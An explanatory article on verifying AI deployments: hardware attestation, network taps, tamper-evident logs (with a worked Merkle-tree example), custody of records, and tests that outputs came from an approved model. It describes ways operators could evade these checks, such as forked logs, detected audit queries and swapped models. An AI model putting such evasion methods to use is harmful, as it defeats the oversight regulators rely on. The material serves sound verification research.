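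Work on chips that outsiders can inspect has begun, but it is slow. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a four-year programme to develop a signing chip whose key depends on tiny variations in its silicon. The same initiative also aims to build a complete open processor with a trusted execution environment, but that project still needs a feasibility study.

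Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on a very similar problem since the 1990s. When a country promises to dismantle warheads, an inspector may need to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. The radiation it gives off could confirm this, but detailed measurements would also reveal secrets of its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a shielded box containing a detector and a small computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

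The host fears that the box will store or transmit the secret measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together. One way to reassure both sides is to make several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. But once a box has measured a real warhead, it may contain secrets, so the host will not let the inspector take it away to examine it.

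Designers responded by making the electronics as simple as possible. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype around a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. Its makers could not have planned to rig a warhead inspection decades later. A modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors or more. After some thirty years of work, arms controllers have not built mutually trusted electronics beyond very simple chips, and they have no accepted method for proving that an electronic system is free of hidden vulnerabilities. That record is discouraging for a guarantee processor, which rival states would both have to trust and which has a harder task than the warhead box. The processor has to check a changing stream of computation for years, while the box checks one thing about one object.

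### Network taps and recomputation

Low-trust compute verification tries to avoid the problem by relying as little as possible on the prover's chips. The verifier places network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, on the links into and out of a group of AI servers. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the prover stores the full data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to supply the matching data to computers in a closed audit room on the prover's site. These computers repeat the declared work and check that it produces the recorded traffic. Only a short answer in an agreed format leaves the room.

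The verifier's taps could be stealing secrets, so the prover receives a copy of everything the taps send out and recomputes the hashes itself. The prover may also pass the signal through its own equipment to remove any hidden message, in which case the verifier gets a copy of the result to confirm that the hashes are unchanged. The parts both sides need to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters and one-way links. These contain no logic, so either side can examine a sample in a laboratory for anything that shouldn't be there.

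Repeating an AI computation requires a fast, complicated processor. In this design, a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts gives the fast machine the declared input but withholds the declared output. Without that output, even a machine rigged to favour the prover can't fake a match and has to do the computation. Each side can run its own pair of machines and compare results.

Supporters of this approach want equipment that can be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months and costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth. That may be optimistic. According to Baker and colleagues, some taps could fit existing AI chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and researchers still have to show how traffic can prove that a cluster ran only the declared work. Baker and colleagues also propose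 sensors such as power meters. If the declared work accounts for only half the electricity the chips used, the verifier has a reason to ask about the rest.

The taps are useful only if all the data passes through them. The verifier has to guard against data leaving the servers by other routes, such as radio signals or power lines, and against data centres the prover never declared. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a memory error or a bug in the audit software. The agreement will collapse if the verifier accuses the prover every time, but the prover can cheat safely if the verifier excuses every mismatch as a malfunction. The parties therefore need to test for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

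### Do both sides need a chip they trust?

Petrie and colleagues argue that rival states are unlikely to find an institution they would all trust with their AI secrets, so a device should fill that role. Baker and colleagues say that checks built into the AI chip could give the clearest view of its work and eventually the smallest margins of error. Taps capture only what crosses a cable. Unlike an audit a week later, a device inside the enclosure can also block a forbidden computation.

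The main objections are that millions of chips are already in use, new designs take years to reach data centres, and neither side can prove to the other that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. Supporters of low-trust verification would rather give each side equipment that it alone trusts and require the results to agree.

Harack and colleagues take a position between these. One of their schemes would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in many data centres and build a single data centre that both sides have verified. That data centre could run checks on secret material without revealing it. Both sides would still have to trust some of the electronics, but the hardest part would be concentrated in a building that both can watch during construction.

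For an agreement between rivals in the next few years, the low-trust approach looks better, mainly because the warhead work shows how little complexity two states that distrust each other can accept. The dispute matters less for the grid agent. Neither the regulator nor the power company made the server's processor, and both may be willing to trust the company that did. The regulator's problem is that the power company has physical access to the processor.

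Baker and colleagues avoid betting on one answer. They propose six layers of verification, each largely independent of the others and able, if fully built, to verify compliance alone:

| Layer | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Clearest view of what the chip does | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware near the chip |
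| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | Can fit existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

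A state that wants to cheat has to find a weakness in every layer, and even if it fools the taps, one of its engineers may report it. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined prover could get around the technical ones until research has made substantial progress. They also designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it doesn't cover most of the machines that open circuit breakers or fly over a battlefield.

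### A data centre, a substation and a drone

Nearly all of these responses can work in a guarded data centre. The building does not move, its cables pass through known points, and hundreds of employees may notice something odd. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, which make a $1,000 attack by an outsider much harder. But if the prover owns the data centre, the guards work for the prover. The verifier then needs its own cameras and seals, or guards from both sides who watch each other. With those in place, taps and recomputation look like the strongest option, with reactive enclosures as a useful addition.

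A substation has far less protection. The grid agent may run in a staffed control room, but its commands go to a controller, a small computer in a cabinet near the breakers, often on a fenced, unstaffed site. Permanent guards would be far too expensive. An enclosure that wipes its keys when opened is also a poor fit, because technicians have good reasons to open the cabinet and the controller has to keep working during a storm. Ordinary seals make more sense. Technicians would have to report each opening, and an inspector would check the reports against the seals.

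Taps still work well in this case. The controller receives short commands at a modest rate, so a sealed recorder could keep all of them, and checking them against the list of permitted breakers takes no AI hardware. The regulator can also compare the record with currents measured elsewhere on the grid, preferably by a neighbouring operator. To hide a forbidden switching operation, the power company would then have to falsify measurements it doesn't control. Regulators usually also have the legal power to enter the site, which treaty inspectors can't assume they will have.

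Most of this is unavailable for the drone. It has no fixed cable to tap, it may fly without radio contact, and an onboard recorder is lost if the aircraft is lost. Inspectors can seal its computer in the hangar, but the force can remove the seal before a mission and, if the drone doesn't return, blame the enemy for the missing evidence. Petrie and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a guarantee processor in a drone could verify which limits its software contains. They say that ensuring nobody swaps out the chip in a conflict is a very difficult problem.

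An enemy that captures a drone can also examine it in a laboratory. A reactive enclosure is worth having in this case, because it may erase the keys and the model before the enemy can read them, and the drone's operator wants it to work. Each drone should also have its own key, which the force can cancel after a loss, so that one captured aircraft cannot impersonate the rest. These measures protect the force from its enemy, but they give a treaty inspector little assurance about the force itself, which can build an identical drone without the enclosure.

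The inspector may do better by checking where drones get their software. Petrie and colleagues propose that data-centre hardware could let a powerful model leave only in encrypted form, for approved devices in known civilian data centres. That could support a claim that a particular civilian model is not secretly running on drones, as long as no copy left the data centre before the hardware was installed. It would not cover a small model that the air force trained on its own computers.

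## Keeping records that can be trusted

Inspectors usually arrive after the event, so even when they trust the hardware, they depend on what it recorded at the time. Suppose an entry in the grid agent's switching log records that the agent opened breaker 7 at 14:02 on 3 March, with approval from a dispatcher called Lee. The regulator wants the entry to be unaltered since it was written. It also wants the log to be complete, with no other breaker movement missing, and the entry to be true, meaning that breaker 7 did open and the approval did come from Lee.

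Cryptography protects the first property very well. It helps with completeness, mainly by making gaps visible. It does little to ensure that the records are true, because a false reading can still carry a valid signature.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest protection is a hash chain, which hashes each new entry together with the previous hash. Altering an entry changes every later hash, so anyone who kept one of those hashes can detect the change. But someone who controls the log can alter an entry and then recompute every hash after it. The chain is therefore useful only if computing the hashes requires a secret that person lacks, or if somebody else holds a recent hash.

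The cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, relied on a secret. Their 1998 design has a machine that an attacker may one day take over and a trusted machine somewhere else, and the two share a starting key. For each entry, the exposed machine uses its current key to compute a tag over the chain value, which nobody can produce without that key. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

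next key = H(current key)

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so a thief who steals the key on Thursday cannot work out Wednesday's keys or forge tags for Wednesday's entries. The thief can still delete those entries, but the trusted machine can derive every key from the first one, so it will detect the loss when it next receives the log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their scheme cannot protect entries made after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. They also note that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, and can reveal it only if the log eventually reaches the trusted machine. If the two machines always have a fast, reliable link, the exposed one may as well send each entry to the other immediately, so the scheme is best suited to equipment that is often out of contact, such as the drone. Travis H. (2006), in *Interesting bit of a quote*,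 reproduces an email in which Kelsey added that such logs only work if the machine records events truthfully when it writes them.

Changing keys protects the log from a hacker or a resentful engineer, but the regulator needs to guard against cheating by the company that keeps the log. A power company that means to cheat has controlled its own server from the first day and may have kept a copy of the starting key.

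Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a model in which one untrusted party writes and signs the whole log. After every new entry, the log keeper has to publish a signed commitment to everything logged so far, and outside auditors collect these commitments. At least one auditor has to be honest. The auditors also have to check entries, since a log keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

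To confirm that a hash-chained log of 80 million events contains a particular one, an auditor might need 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach reduced the proof to 3 kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a tree.

### An eight-entry tree, worked by hand

A Merkle tree hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single value remains. That value, the root, summarises the whole log. Real hashes are too long to work out on paper, so this example combines two numbers with a toy rule: multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. Anyone could cheat this rule, but the steps are the same as in a real tree. Assume that the eight entries hash to the numbers in the bottom row:

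```
                       50
              _________|_________
             |                   |
            83                   43
          ___|___             ___|___
         |       |           |       |
        36       25         16       85
       /  \     /  \       /  \     /  \
      24  52   33  18     71  29   90  45
entry  1   2    3   4      5   6    7   8
```

The first pair gives 3 × 24 + 7 × 52 = 436, so the number above it is 36. The same calculation gives the other numbers, up to the root, which is 50. The company signs the root and gives it to the regulator.

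In June, the company has to show that entry 6 was in the log. It sends the entry and three numbers, 71, 85 and 83, which together form an inclusion proof. The regulator hashes the entry, gets 29, and works upwards:

1. 3 × 71 + 7 × 29 = 416, which gives 16.
2. 3 × 16 + 7 × 85 = 643, which gives 43.
3. 3 × 83 + 7 × 43 = 550, which gives 50.

The result matches the signed root, so the entry is genuine. If the company had altered the entry and its hash had become 30, the same steps would have given 23, 64 and finally 97.

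A consistency proof shows that a later log has only added to an earlier one. When the log had six entries, its root was 61, which came from combining 83 and 16 (3 × 83 + 7 × 16 = 361, which gives 61). Suppose the regulator kept that root and now also holds the new root, 50. The company sends 83, 16 and 85. The regulator combines 83 and 16 to get the old root, 61. Then 16 and 85 give 43, and 83 and 43 give 50. Both calculations use the same 83 and 16, so the first six entries have not changed.

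Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* defines both proofs for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It requires one prefix when hashing an entry and a different one when hashing a pair, so nobody can pass off a number from the middle of the tree as an entry.

Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and an inclusion proof gains one hash. The example log had eight (2³) entries, so its proof needed three hashes. A million is just under 2²⁰, so an inclusion proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof for the same log needs at most 21 hashes.

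The company can therefore prove one entry without handing over the other 999,999. The hashes may still reveal information, because entries in a switching log are easy to guess. A reader could hash guesses such as "breaker 7 opened, 14:02" until one matched. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest log keeper can maintain two versions of a log, each with its own hash tree, and show them to different readers. Suppose the agent opens a breaker it should not have opened, and the surge destroys a transformer. The power company shows the regulator a log that omits the command, and shows its insurer a log that includes it, to support a claim for the transformer. Both logs have valid signatures, and every inclusion proof works. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can give different readers inconsistent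 views, and say that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The company cannot merge the two trees again, because no consistency proof can connect them. If the regulator and the insurer compare roots, they will have strong evidence in the form of two contradictory signed statements, but they may never make that comparison.

Outside witnesses can do this routinely. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, runs a public server that looks up people's encryption keys. His *Building a Transparent Keyserver* explains that the server sends each new root to three witnesses run by different organisations. Each witness stores the last root it signed for that log, requests a consistency proof, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Users' software rejects any root with fewer than two witness signatures. Any two pairs of the three witnesses share at least one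 member, so the server cannot get two signatures on each of two conflicting histories unless a witness cheats too. The process adds less than a second to each update.

The witnesses trusted by users must overlap with those trusted by the people checking the log. A post on the mailing list for Sigsum, a similar log, explains that if the two trust completely separate witnesses, the log keeper could show each set of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. Valsorda calculates that if users accept signatures from any three of ten witnesses, the people checking the log need signatures from at least eight.

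Witnesses can also be less independent than they appear. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated witness devices held by trusted custodians, but one team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for the whole network. The article calls for more independent organisations and stresses that witnesses don't examine what the entries contain. Someone who can recognise a bad entry still has to read the log, and Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often do some of the necessary checks and forget the rest.

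A neighbouring grid operator could act as a witness for the power company, since witnessing takes little work and doesn't expose the log entries. An ally could do the same for the drone's mission log, but it would learn when the log grew and by how much. That would reveal the pace of operations, so the force might prefer to send a root at fixed hours. While the drone is out of radio contact, no witness can sign a new root, so the force could rewrite the log for that part of the flight before anyone else had a root to compare it with.

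### How long a record takes to exist

There is always a delay between an action and its record, during which a crash can erase the record or an intruder can change it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with intruders. Many audit tools queue events and process them later, and earlier research had shown that an attacker could tamper with the queue before then. The paper's system, Nitro, immediately creates a tag for each event inside the operating system's kernel, then replaces the key used to make the tag. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for each other.

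Logging speed also affects completeness, and a log can pass every cryptographic check while missing most of what happened. On a 36-core machine under seven kinds of heavy load, an earlier tamper-evident system called QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% of its records. Nitro lost 0% to 2.2%, with 10 to 25 times less processing overhead. When Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper-evident protection, the combination lost 10% to 52%.

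A variant called Nitro-R saves more time by dropping duplicates before it creates the tags. In the tests, it treated repeats of an event within one second as duplicates. That is sensible for tracing a break-in, but if an agent sends the same breaker command three times within a second, a regulator who counts commands needs to see all three.

Nitro also keeps its records in memory and sends them to storage about once a second. An intruder can't alter them unnoticed, but a power cut would erase roughly the last second of records, which may be the ones investigators most want to see.

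*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, August 2026) describes a program that checks requests to an AI system against a written policy and returns a decision. If the program answers before a record is in storage, the evidence may not survive a crash. The prototype therefore returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt identifies the request and the record, gives the record's sequence number, and shows whether the computer has confirmed that the record is in permanent storage. The log contains hashes and selected details instead of the full request, so that it doesn't become a second store of private data.

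Beshane measured what each promise costs on an Apple M4 Pro with four workers sending requests:

| What happens before the answer | Median delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signed record, not yet in permanent storage | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, contents confirmed in storage | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Signed record, contents and file details confirmed | 16.0 ms | 244 |

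Waiting for storage made the system more than 100 times slower. Extra workers didn't help, because the program handles one record at a time to keep the numbering in order. The delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

The test used one simple policy on one computer, and it assumed that the operating system and the disk correctly reported when data was safe. Still, the figures are more useful than those published for the system's previous version, which Beshane says the released software did not reproduce. A delay of 16 milliseconds is trivial for an agent that sends a few switching commands an hour. But the drone's software may assess dozens of objects in every frame of video, so it would quickly reach the limit of about 240 records a second. It could record only the targets it proposes, or store many records in one operation, which would make the gap slightly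 longer.

The program later groups its records into signed Merkle trees, and sealing 100,000 records takes about a tenth of a second. Receipts are most useful when someone other than the company holds them. If the regulator has the switching gateway's receipts, for example, the company has to produce a matching record and an inclusion proof for each one. But Beshane notes that whoever holds the signing key can still leave out records that are not yet in a sealed tree, or keep two histories if there is no witness. A receipt also doesn't prove that any model ran.

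### No record, no action

Numbering the entries exposes a gap in the middle of a log. If entry 4,118 comes straight after 4,116, entry 4,117 is missing. Beshane's prototype will not open a log with such a gap. If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of skipping a number.

Numbering the entries is less useful for detecting deletions at the end of a log. If someone removes everything after entry 4,116, the log looks as if nothing more happened. Schneier and Kelsey's solution is for the machine to register each new log with the trusted machine and write a special last entry when it closes the log, so a log without that entry is suspect. If a log never closes, the machine can send a heartbeat, a short signed message at regular intervals that gives the number of the latest entry. Once the regulator has a heartbeat from 14:03 with the number 4,118, the company can't pass off a log that ends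 at 4,116 as complete. If the heartbeats stop, the regulator knows within a minute or so to ask why. A drone under radio silence can't send heartbeats, so its operator can easily use the radio silence to explain away a gap.

None of this helps if an action was never logged. But if the switching gateway is the only route to the breakers, it can send each command only after it has a receipt for a stored record. Valsorda's key server works this way, and rejects a user's new key if it can't log the change. To cover a crash between the record and the action, the gateway can write one entry for what it is about to do and another for the result. Inspectors can then investigate any action that has the first entry but not the second.

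The rule can be dangerous in a power grid. A short circuit may have to be cut off within a fraction of a second to prevent a fire or a wider failure, but under the rule a full disk or a slow witness would leave the breaker closed. In a bad storm, when communications fail and every device is writing to the log, applying the rule strictly could cause a blackout.

The company could apply the rule only to switching that can wait. The agent would need a stored record before rerouting power to save money, while protective equipment would act at once and write its record afterwards, marked as late. The company might then label too much switching as urgent, so the regulator should count the late entries. The regulator can also compare the log with the breakers themselves, since many have a mechanical counter that goes up with every operation. If the counter has advanced by nine since the last visit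 but the log shows eight movements, the regulator has found a discrepancy that cryptographic checks on the log can't explain.

The drone is an easier case when it is attacking. If it can't write a record, it doesn't fire, and the usual result is a lost chance to hit the target. That reasoning fails for a defensive weapon when an incoming missile is two seconds away.

### Stuxnet and the false reading

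Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows that an intact log can contain false readings. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses an early version that infected the controllers for valves and pressure sensors. Each controller could serve up to 984 centrifuges. The plant's own program kept running, but the malware controlled what the program received from the sensors and what reached the valves. The security company Symantec found that the malware saved readings from normal operation and replayed them during an attack so that the operators would notice nothing. The recording was 21 seconds long and played in a loop.

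A hash chain in the control room would have preserved all of those readings unaltered. The alarm software would have found nothing wrong, because it received the same false numbers as the operators.

One remedy is to have each sensor sign its readings together with a counter. A replayed reading would then carry an old number, and the control room could reject it. This protects readings on their way from the sensor to the log, but the readings can still be wrong. If a power company moves a current sensor to a different cable, the sensor will keep producing correctly signed and numbered readings, but from the wrong cable.

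A neighbouring operator's current measurements are a better test, as long as the neighbour's meters have no connection to the company's controllers. An early version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system that was supposed to detect faults and isolate failing centrifuges, so a second system on the same controllers would not have been an independent check. Real measurements also fluctuate slightly, so a program that looked for exact repeats might have detected a 21-second loop, though a better forgery would get past it.

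Fewer outside instruments are available to check the drone's log. A satellite image may confirm that a vehicle burned at a certain place and time, but not what the drone's camera showed before the strike. The force operating the drone controls both the camera and the log.

### Who holds the record and who may read it

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the main difficulty was obtaining the car's record of the crash. In April 2019, a Model S with Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran off the end of a road in Florida and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Electrek (2025), which drew on the trial transcript, the car packed its sensor video and other data into one file within about three minutes, sent the file to Tesla's server, and deleted its own copy.

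The police repeatedly tried to get the data, and Tesla maintained in the lawsuit that it could not be found. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* report that he needed only minutes with a copy of the car's Autopilot computer to find key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla replied that it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

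In August 2025 the jury held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, even though the driver admitted he had been distracted, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the suggestions of deleted data in its discussion of the punitive award. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot would work and done more to keep drivers attentive. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that Tesla then asked the court to throw out the verdict.

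The evidence went missing for years without anyone having to forge anything, because Tesla had the only complete copy and outsiders couldn't be sure it existed. If the car had also sent the file's hash and the time to an independent body, the police could have shown on the first day that a file existed, and later checked that Tesla had handed over the right one. They might still have needed a court order to get the file. The plaintiffs were also lucky that the car's computer survived, because a worse crash could have destroyed the traces in it.

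Airliners have long carried a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, both built to survive a crash, and the state's investigators take charge of them after an accident. International rules define the purpose of the investigation as preventing accidents, not assigning blame, and restrict the release of voice recordings, which gives crews more reason to accept a microphone in the cockpit. People trust these records mostly because of who holds the recorders, and very little because of cryptography. The records can still be incomplete for a simple reason, as when an Alaska Airlines jet lost a door plug in January 2024 and nobody switched off the voice recorder before it recorded over the audio of the accident.

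The rules for cars are less settled. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane in traffic without the driver's constant attention, requires a recorder to log when the system switches on or off and when it signals the driver to take over. Each entry is timestamped and can be linked to the software version. The entries show whether the person or the system was driving, but not what the cameras captured. In the United States, a 2015 law makes the data in a car's crash recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read it. The law does not give the owner control of the much more detailed data on a manufacturer's server.

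The grid regulator can copy the aviation model quite closely by requiring the power company to send encrypted log entries to an outside archive as they are written, and having the archive release them after an incident. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry has its own encryption key, which depends on the type of entry, so the trusted machine can let an inspector read every breaker command without revealing, for example, the entries about building security. The inspector can check that the entries are genuine but can't change them.

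The same method could let an ally read the approvals in a drone's mission log without seeing the images. Armed forces would probably insist on running the trusted machine themselves, and would then decide which keys the ally receives. Proposals to record how software selects targets, or to seal a record of each engagement, have the same problem unless someone outside the force has a right to open the record.

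## Checking that outputs came from the approved model

Suppose the regulator tests the grid agent for months and approves it. The power company then finds the model expensive to run and replaces it with a smaller one during busy hours. It might instead quantize the model, which means storing the weights at lower precision, or retrain it to restore power faster. The commands still look the same, but they now come from a system the regulator hasn't tested.

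This kind of substitution happens in commercial AI services. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 gave outputs that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports similar results for unofficial resellers, including one whose "GPT-5" was statistically distinguishable from the official model. Outputs can also differ by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' outputs for weeks before anyone noticed.

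Attesting that the approved weights are loaded doesn't prove that they produced the outputs, because the machine could leave them unused and get its answers from another source. Inference verification therefore starts by examining the outputs themselves.

### Rerunning a random sample

The most direct method is to rerun the approved model on recorded inputs. The company records every input and output and commits to the records with a hash. The regulator waits for the hash before picking records at random, because a company that knew the selection in advance could use the approved model for those inputs only. The company has to supply the selected records, and the regulator feeds the inputs to its own copy of the approved model and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.

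If a fraction f of the outputs came from another model, each random pick misses the substitution with probability 1 − f. The chance that n picks include at least one substituted output is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the company substituted 1% of the outputs, 300 samples give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 samples work about as well for a million outputs as for ten thousand. Rarer substitutions take far more work to find:

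| Share of outputs substituted | Samples for a 95% chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Sampling therefore works well against a company that regularly swaps models to save money, but it would probably miss a single swap at a decisive moment. If a force used an unapproved model for one target among 10,000, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it. An inspector should rerun every proposal that led to a strike and sample only the rest. The grid agent is easier to check because, at three switching commands an hour, it issues only about 2,200 a month, and the regulator could rerun them all.

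Rerunning the model to check an output takes less computing time than generating the output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to wait for the one before. The verifier already has the whole output, so it can process all the tokens together. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this often processes three to five times as many tokens in the same time.

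The formula assumes that the comparison never makes a mistake. If the comparison recognises only half of the substituted outputs, the 95% falls to 78%. It may also reject outputs that did come from the approved model. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per output, an honest company has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. At that rate, a regulator should expect about three failures from an honest company and investigate only if there are clearly more.

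### Why honest reruns disagree

Two machines can run identical weights on identical input and get different results, because computers round numbers and the rounded total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and the order in which it adds the pieces depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests it is handling.

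The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and all the text after that token may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers.

Special software can make the results identical as long as the hardware and the program stay the same. This would work for the grid agent, since the regulator could buy the same model of server and demand an exact match. It would also work for the drone if the inspector had an identical onboard computer. A large data centre with several generations of processors needs a comparison that allows for small rounding differences.

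*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Rounding affects large activations less than small ones, so the prover's software saves only the 128 largest values from the last layer, once every 32 tokens, and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier reruns the model over the same text and compares its values with the saved ones. Computers store each value as a scale and a string of digits, and the check fails if the scale differs for more than 38 of the 128 values or if the digits differ too much.

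In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest runs on different processors and software had at most 28 wrong scales. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC therefore accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. The perfect score is less surprising because they chose the limits after studying some of the same measurements, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

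They expect much more trouble with slight retraining and small changes to the prompt, and the margin was also narrow for weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16. A more basic limit is that the saved values show only that the approved model processed the text, which another model may have written. This is a serious gap for the grid agent, because the regulator wants to know which model chose the breaker.

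DiFR closes this gap by checking the choice itself. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the draw. If the verifier's run picks token v but the record contains token c, the method measures the gap between their totals:

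gap = (score of v + T × noise of v) − (score of c + T × noise of c)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the random numbers affect the totals. Suppose the regulator's rerun gives breaker 7 a total of 12.40 and breaker 9 a total of 12.38, but the log shows that the system chose breaker 9. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but it would be a poor explanation if breaker 9 had scored 8.10. The first case should still worry the regulator, because it means a rounding error could decide which district loses power.

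More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, so DiFR averages the gaps over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues judged it by how well it separated honest from altered runs with false alarms at or below 1%:

- It detected weights cut to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens.
- Storing the model's working memory in 8 bits took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.
- On the model with the most rounding noise, the standard measure missed a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mixture of processors. With matching processors it found the change within a few thousand tokens.

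These verdicts apply to a batch of outputs. If a breaker command is 20 tokens long, a batch of 5,000 tokens contains 250 commands. DiFR could show that the power company ran a degraded model in March, but probably not that the degraded model opened breaker 9 on March 14. A second version of DiFR compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but like TOPLOC, it doesn't check whether the approved model chose the text.

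All these methods need the weights and the complete input, including any hidden instructions, and DiFR normally needs the seed too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a customer of a closed commercial model never has them. If the grid agent runs on such a model, the supplier has to let the regulator rerun it in a secure room. The drone's operator would also have to hand over camera images, which it may guard more closely than the software.

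### Testing from outside

A verifier with no access to the records can still put questions to the model and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues treat this as a standard statistical problem, deciding whether two sets of samples came from the same source. They used 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each from both the service and the reference model, 250 answers a side. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes a distance from the average similarities:

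distance = (similarity within reference) + (similarity within service) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. To find out how large the distance can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recompute it after each shuffle.

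With false alarms set at 5%, the test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It detected retraining on just 1,000 examples more than half the time, which is encouraging for a regulator worried that an engineer has retrained the model. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When it had access only to characters and not tokens, it missed a quarter of the swaps between two Llama models, one almost nine times the size of the other. It caught every swap between unrelated models. Gao and colleagues paid less than a dollar for each audit of a commercial service.

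A company may substitute an unapproved model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detected substitution that affected 10% of requests, using a few hundred queries, and met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services tested. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses a few hundred output tokens per audit. With so few queries or tokens needed, cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

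A bigger problem is that a provider may recognise audit questions and treat them differently from ordinary ones, as *One Token Is Enough* and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) both warn. The second paper combines the evidence from all the questions, so a few unrecognised ones can still flag the provider, but this does not help if the provider recognises them all. A pass is therefore weak evidence about traffic outside the test, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating it as a certificate of faithful service.

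*From Models to Services* (2026) surveys defences against dishonest providers and finds that model equality testing is the only one a customer can run alone, but it requires reference weights. Without them, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones to check for drift.

The regulator has an approved copy of the grid agent to compare outputs against. Querying the deployed agent is harder, because it has no public interface and the company would know when an inspector was asking. An inspector can show test images to a drone in its hangar, but cannot query it over the battlefield. Outside testing suits these two systems less well than it suits the online services for which researchers designed it.

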